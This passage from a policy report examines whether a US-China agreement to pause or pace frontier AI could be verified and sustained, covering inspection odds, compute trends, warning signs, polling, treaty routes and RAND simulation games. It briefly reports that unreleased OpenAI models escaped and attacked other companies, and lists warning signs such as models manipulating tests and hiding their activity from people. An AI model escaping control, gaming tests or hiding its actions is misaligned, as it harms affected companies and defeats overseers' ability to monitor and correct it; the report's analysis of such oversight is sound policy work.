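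Inspectors would also have to be quick. In Gan's model, they would have 12 months to catch a secret project at the start of a pause and 5.7 months after two years. The game-theory example required a one-in-three chance of catching the cheat in time when the prize for a decisive lead was small, and an eight-in-nine chance when it was large. If inspectors have the same chance of finding the project every month, the smaller prize requires a monthly chance of roughly 3 percent over 12 months, or 7 percent over 5.7 months. The larger prize requires 17 percent over 12 months, or 32 percent over 5.7 months.

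In the past, detecting cheating from outside took longer than any of these. It took about five years with Russia's missile and China's banned gas. If that is the average, the chance of detecting cheating within 12 months is 18 percent.

Several independent checks would improve the odds of catching cheating in time. Baker and colleagues list six: security features in chips, data taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project in time, all six together would have an 88 percent chance. Only the last three are available now, and together they would have a 66 percent chance. Even that is too high, because a team small and loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers would probably get through the interviews too.

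### Where monitoring gets harder

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. The draft's 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips within two years to stay equally strict, and inspections would soon have to cover home computers. A single invention can also speed up the decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

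Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. They think governments could track the people involved, since only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a different kind of AI unnoticed. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. In their view, verification would provide time to understand new abilities and build defences before those abilities spread.

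Automated research is even harder to monitor, because the models that serve customers can also design and test their successors. To distinguish research from customer use, inspectors would have to examine what people ask the models to do, which is far more intrusive than measuring chips. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not yet advance research much in this way, but warned that monitoring might become impossible once models could. The evidence that IFP collected a year later suggests that models are gaining this ability. The limits that IFP's version of pacing would need are therefore among the hardest to verify.

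Inspectors also cannot recall an open-weight model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the draft's ceiling, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The draft would let people keep using these models but would limit further training to 10²³ operations. Sixteen chips could do that much in 73 days, so the limit would depend heavily on the honesty of people with unmonitored clusters.

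Inspections could expose secrets, which raises the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Under the draft, a developer planning a run above 10²² operations would have to show the Technical Body all its code and training data. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits, but the rival would then have the least assurance about the sites it suspected most.

As a partial solution, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors run their tests on a small cluster of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and operates the machines, while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the cluster and lets out only a short answer, such as whether a model complies. In another version, which IFP describes, both governments would have to trust an AI system to read the secret material and report only whether there was a breach. Its operators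 would then wipe its memory.

### "Impossible to verify"

McGuire writes that any agreement to limit Chinese AI would be "impossible to verify", but he offers no technical argument. His own strategy assumes some verification is possible, since it relies on superior American models to expose cheating.

IFP finds that no technology for checking how another party uses its chips is mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. IFP warns that without better tools, an agreement to pace AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

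A broad ban on AI is easier to check than a narrow one, whereas Cold War negotiators usually made treaties verifiable by narrowing what they covered. An inspector can tell from the power supply whether a data centre is off, but needs much better tools to tell whether a running one is doing forbidden research or customer service. The draft agreement therefore makes owners switch off any chips that inspectors cannot monitor adequately. McGuire is close to right about the limits that governments might find tolerable now. He is probably wrong about a shutdown of large data centres, though smaller hidden clusters would still be a problem.

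Money and time could change this. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chips whose built-in monitoring could withstand a capable state, with weaker versions possible in months. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to form a consortium that would build a fully verifiable data centre and give researchers hardware to experiment on. An ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is very little for this industry.

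IFP also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team has cheated. Until someone runs tests like these, nobody can say how well the methods would work against a determined government.

### Warning signs instead of trust

Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible but does not think a deal needs it. Cheating only has to be detectable and carry serious enough consequences that complying is the better choice. Wagman assumes that the United States and China will not agree on privacy, censorship or military AI. They would need to agree only on the catastrophes that neither wants and on the warning signs that would require specified work to slow or stop.

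| Warning sign | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| AI quickly taking over more AI research | The developer, or inspectors with its records |
| Models getting better at manipulating tests | People who test the models |
| A sharp rise in dangerous biological or hacking ability | People who test the models |
| Unusual growth in the use of compute | Partly visible from outside |
| Methods that make it harder for people to see what AI is doing | The developer, or inspectors on site |

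Only the growth in compute is even partly visible to a foreign government. For everything else, each side would depend on information from the other's developers or from inspectors inside their offices, so the plan requires access even though it does not require trust. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could supply some of this information, but Wagman points out that they solve the problem within a laboratory, not between rivals. Beijing would have little reason to accept a report from evaluators Anthropic had invited in.

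Agreeing in advance on how to slow AI development would spare the two governments from negotiating during an emergency. However, they would need to set numerical thresholds for the warning signs. "Rapid growth" in automated research could mean 10 percent a year or 10 percent a month, and the country that was ahead would probably want the looser threshold.

Joint AI limits would be harder to enforce than international financial standards. Members of the Financial Action Task Force assess one another's controls and publicly list countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. This pressure works best on countries that badly need foreign banks. The United States and China are much harder to isolate, so if either ignored a warning sign, the main penalty would be that the other stopped limiting its own AI.

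### Breaches that a government did not intend

A government may also break an agreement because it cannot control its own companies or officials. China is more centralised than the United States, but its local officials may still disobey Beijing. They earn promotion partly by delivering growth and investment, which gives them a reason to shield companies that bring both. Under a national air pollution plan that ran from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. AI companies and data centres, such as the speech-technology firm iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud computing centres in Guizhou, are now valuable local assets too.

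China's national regulators have little independence from political leaders and tend to enforce rules in campaigns. If the leaders wanted an AI company to succeed, a regulator might at first overlook a small omission in the company's report and eventually overlook a forbidden training run.

Companies may deceive Beijing as well. In 2023 security researchers found that the shopping app of Pinduoduo, one of China's largest online retailers, had exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect data about users and rival apps. An AI developer facing similar competition might hide a project from its own government.

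China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. International inspectors work there alongside two national agencies, and the arrangement has a good reputation even though neither agency is independent of the Communist Party. This suggests that an AI agreement could work without independent Chinese regulators, as long as the regulators were competent and outside inspectors visited regularly.

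In the United States, the main weakness is that the law requires little of AI companies. California and New York make frontier developers publish safety frameworks, but according to IFP, neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its unreleased models had escaped and attacked other companies. Bills introduced in Congress would help. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models that only their staff use, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would better protect employees who report dangers.

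A ban on research could also conflict with the Constitution. Since 1946 American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private work. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech, and the government dropped the best-known test case in 1979. Inspection has a firmer legal basis. Two federal inspectors are based at every commercial nuclear power plant, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the chemical weapons ban.

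After a breach, the other side would have to judge whether the government had ordered it or merely failed to prevent it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government that promptly reports a violation probably did not order it, while one that says nothing about a large project on its own territory may be complicit. The draft agreement obliges governments to stop and report any forbidden training run they discover. But a government that expects sanctions or air strikes if it confesses will be tempted to keep quiet. If a secret project could win the race within months, the other side may also not want to wait for an explanation.

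## What polls, surveys and simulation exercises show about support for a deal

Even a deal that inspectors could verify would need political support, and in the United States that support would have to last through elections. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but no pollster seems to have asked them directly whether they want a binding agreement with China to slow it down. The evidence therefore comes from related questions.

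### Americans want slower AI, and many want to lead

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

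AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so its figures deserve more weight than those from panels that people sign up for themselves. Other polls that month had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, and 71 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails.

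Many Americans also care about leading in AI. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, and 22 percent called it not too important or not important at all. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the 2,000 adults in a spring 2025 RAND survey rated American leadership at six or more out of ten. The two surveys used different scales, so the lower Pew figure does not show that interest in leading has fallen.

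Support for a ban on advanced AI depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels in June. It asked about a ban on AI more powerful than today's that would last until research proved such systems safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 66 percent chose the standards and 21 percent chose the ban. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it. Supporters of a halt and supporters of safety tests could both agree with that statement.

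The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found that nearly three-quarters of adults support slow, heavily regulated AI development. This is good evidence of public caution, but domestic regulation is a much smaller step than a treaty with a rival.

### When the question mentions China

Pollsters have often asked Americans to choose between caution on AI and staying ahead of China, and most respondents usually choose caution. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, described by Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The polling firm Change Research presented a starker trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority wanted stricter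 rules even if China might take the lead, but gives no percentages, so the majority could be narrow. In March 2025, most voters had also told the firm that they wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI.

These questions assume that only the United States would hold back. A deal would also bind China, which should make it more attractive to people who expect China to comply. But in a poll from 2024 or earlier, the America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement on AI. Support for rapid American AI development still rose to only 33 percent after the pollsters raised the threat from China. The project produces political messaging and advises readers on how to use its results, so its wording calls for some caution.

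People can distrust a rival and still want a treaty with it, especially if they think inspectors would catch cheating. In a 1982 poll by CBS News and the *New York Times*, roughly seven in ten Americans favoured a nuclear freeze with the Soviet Union, but most opposed one if either side could cheat without detection. Support for an AI deal might be just as fragile, since nobody can yet verify most of the limits under discussion.

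In August 2025 a University of Maryland survey gave people arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. One argument against was that enemies who used such weapons could gain an advantage. Seventy-four percent favoured a ban enforced by an international agency, down from 81 percent a year earlier. Among Republicans, 75 percent favoured it. Support for a cap on frontier AI may be lower, because few voters use autonomous weapons but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and a cap might delay products and medical research that they want.

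Pollsters could cheaply test whether people's support for an AI deal depends on whether they expect cheating to be caught. They could describe the same deal to everyone, tell one randomly chosen group that inspectors would probably catch any cheating and another that inspectors probably would not, and compare support in the two groups.

Voters might also care who would run the regime. When asked in the RAND survey whom they would trust to manage increasingly capable AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Most of those who chose a manager picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. In a statistical model that held other attitudes constant, each extra point of worry about Chinese leadership, on a ten-point scale, raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14 percent. It had no clear effect on support for a multinational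 partnership. The question did not specify whether China would be a partner, and some respondents may have pictured an alliance of democracies. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 55 percent supported coordinating standards even with allies.

Americans seem open to dealing with Beijing in general. The conservative think tank American Compass surveyed 1,000 people before the Beijing summit in May 2026, and they preferred a deal on economic cooperation to a hard line by 66 to 12 percent. The 39 percent it classed as China hawks also preferred a deal, by 55 to 24 percent. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2026 that more than half of Americans favour cooperation and engagement with China. But even the younger respondents in the American Compass survey overwhelmingly opposed selling China the most advanced chips. A president would therefore probably find it easier to defend matching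 limits than giving Beijing chips in return for limits.

### What anyone knows about Chinese opinion

There seems to be no public poll on whether Chinese people want limits on frontier AI. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 90 percent of respondents to a survey in China between April and June 2025 wanted their country to play an active role in world affairs. An active role could mean leading an AI treaty or winning an AI race, so this result doesn't show whether they would support limits.

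The polling company Ipsos found in 2024 that 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. The gap suggests that Beijing faces less public pressure than Washington to slow AI development, though people who like AI products may still fear losing control of stronger systems.

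Polling on politics in China has two further problems. Foreign organisations must work through licensed Chinese firms and get official approval for social surveys, which limits what they can ask. Respondents may also hide their views. Researchers can estimate how many do by using a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. One random group gets an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages gives an estimate of the share who agree with it. In a 2024 study by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, support for the Communist Party was above 90 percent when people were asked directly and between 50 and 70 percent in list experiments. Direct questions about a policy that Xi had endorsed could be just as misleading.

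There is even less evidence about Chinese experts. Sheehan's two rankings of AI risks came from small groups, and the scientists who signed international warnings were self-selected, like the American company employees who signed the July letter. Neither the rankings nor the signatures show what a typical expert thinks. Xi can also make a deal without winning an election or opposition votes, so public and expert opinion in China probably matters more to how long an agreement would last than to whether Beijing would sign it.

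### Why a hawk might find it easier

President Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, visited Beijing in 1972, and Americans still say that it takes a Nixon to go to China. The argument is that voters cannot easily judge an arms agreement, so they look at who supports it. Suppose a hawkish president would back 80 percent of good deals and 10 percent of bad ones, while a dovish president would back 95 percent of good deals and 60 percent of bad ones. A voter who assumes that half of all proposed deals are good should be 89 percent confident that a deal is good if the hawk supports it, but only 61 percent confident if the dove does.

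*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) uses a formal model and historical evidence to examine how doves overcome this credibility gap. A dovish president can do this by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators. In the example, if a senator with the hawk's standards independently backed the dove's deal, the voter's confidence would rise to 93 percent. But such senators know their support is valuable and can ask for something in return, which is the premium in the title. While seeking Republican votes for New START in 2010, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the country's nuclear weapons complex.

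Survey experiments support the first part of the argument. In 2019 Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks published a series of them, randomly assigning Americans to read about a hawkish or a dovish president making a conciliatory move towards a rival. Respondents approved more when the president was a hawk, even when the move failed. They had more confidence in a hawk's policy and tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

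Trump, who says that whoever wins AI wins, might therefore be better placed to sell a deal than a president known for wanting restraint. This is untested, because the experiments were not about AI. Voters also have doubts about Trump on this subject, and only 31 percent approved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll. Since most voters already want slower development, a hawk's endorsement might be more useful for persuading senators than for persuading the public.

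Arguments alone may do little to change public opinion. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), from GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford University, reports an experiment in which Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China. Most messages barely changed their views, but GovAI estimates that one, a warning about the dangers of such a race, led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

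### How an American president can commit the country

A president can make a promise to China in several ways, and the easiest ones to make are also the easiest to abandon.

| Route | Approval needed | How the next president could undo it | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Give notice under the exit clause, probably without asking the Senate | ABM Treaty, 1972 |
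| Executive agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Leave the agreement, though only Congress could repeal a law that carries it out | SALT I interim agreement, 1972 |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | None | End it, with notice if the text requires it | Hotline, 1963 |
| Political statement | None | Stop following it | Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 |

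If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 and New START by 71 to 26, but rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, when only 48 senators voted for it. Neither party is close to holding 67 seats, so an AI treaty would need votes from both.

A president might not be able to avoid Congress by calling the deal something other than a treaty. A 1961 law bars presidents from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments except by treaty or with authority from Congress. A cap that covered military AI would probably fall under that law. A cap on private companies would almost certainly need legislation too, because a president's promise alone gives regulators little power to inspect a data centre or fine its owner.

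The need for Senate approval makes a treaty hard to enter but does little to keep the United States in it. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to withdraw. Presidents have since left treaties, including the ABM Treaty, on their own authority. In December 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could attach a similar rule to an AI deal, though no court has tested such a rule.

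For Beijing, the most durable part of an American commitment might therefore be the domestic law that limits American companies. A new president could enforce it weakly but could not repeal it alone. Suppose Chinese leaders thought each new president had a 30 percent chance of abandoning a deal. An eight-year agreement signed in 2027 would have a 49 percent chance of surviving the winners of the 2028 and 2032 elections. If legislation reduced the risk to 10 percent each time, the chance would rise to 81 percent. Chinese leaders saw Washington abandon the Iran deal after inspectors found that Iran was complying, so they may put the initial risk above 30 percent.

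Americans have the opposite worry about China, where one leader can make or withdraw a promise quickly. Neither country's constitution can guarantee that a deal will last.

### Playing out the race

In simulation exercises, participants act as governments and make decisions under pressure. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that grew out of workshops in 2018, in which teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. There are usually four teams, and a game takes four to five hours.

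The game's lead facilitators drew lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Players often reached international agreements but then struggled to make them hold. Good endings nearly always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These lessons describe patterns in the facilitators' own recollections, which an independent party gathered systematically, and do not include a success rate. The rules also shape the results, because players will learn that they need to cooperate if the designers make racing very dangerous.

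RAND's exercises are shorter, at two hours each. Girven, who works there, counts 52 runs of nine crises over about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players a session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the RAND scenario closest to a race with China. Players advised the American president after learning that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is often defined as AI that matches people at most mental work. In the second turn, an American company announced that it had already reached AGI and asked the government for support.

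The players' recommendations depended on which danger they thought was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or obstructing China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead favoured a more aggressive response. This pattern fits the formal models, in which the choice depends on the size of the danger and of the prize. But the players held their own opinions rather than assigned ones, so those who favoured an understanding may have wanted one before the exercise began.

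Nobody in these six sessions played China, so the sessions cannot show how often the two governments would reach a deal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion volume, covers four runs of a RAND scenario called Robot Insurgency, which has the same limitation because its players also gave advice as senior American officials. The samples are also small. If four of six groups had agreed on a deal, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anything from 22 to 96 percent.

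Players cannot lose a real election or war, which may make them bolder or more generous than real officials. An American playing Xi also has to guess what Xi would accept. The exercises are better for learning what officials would need to know in a crisis. In the RAND sessions, players spent much of their time trying to judge whether the technical claims from China and the American company were true. A more informative exercise would put former Chinese and American officials on opposite sides, repeat the same crisis many times, and randomly vary how well each side could inspect the other.
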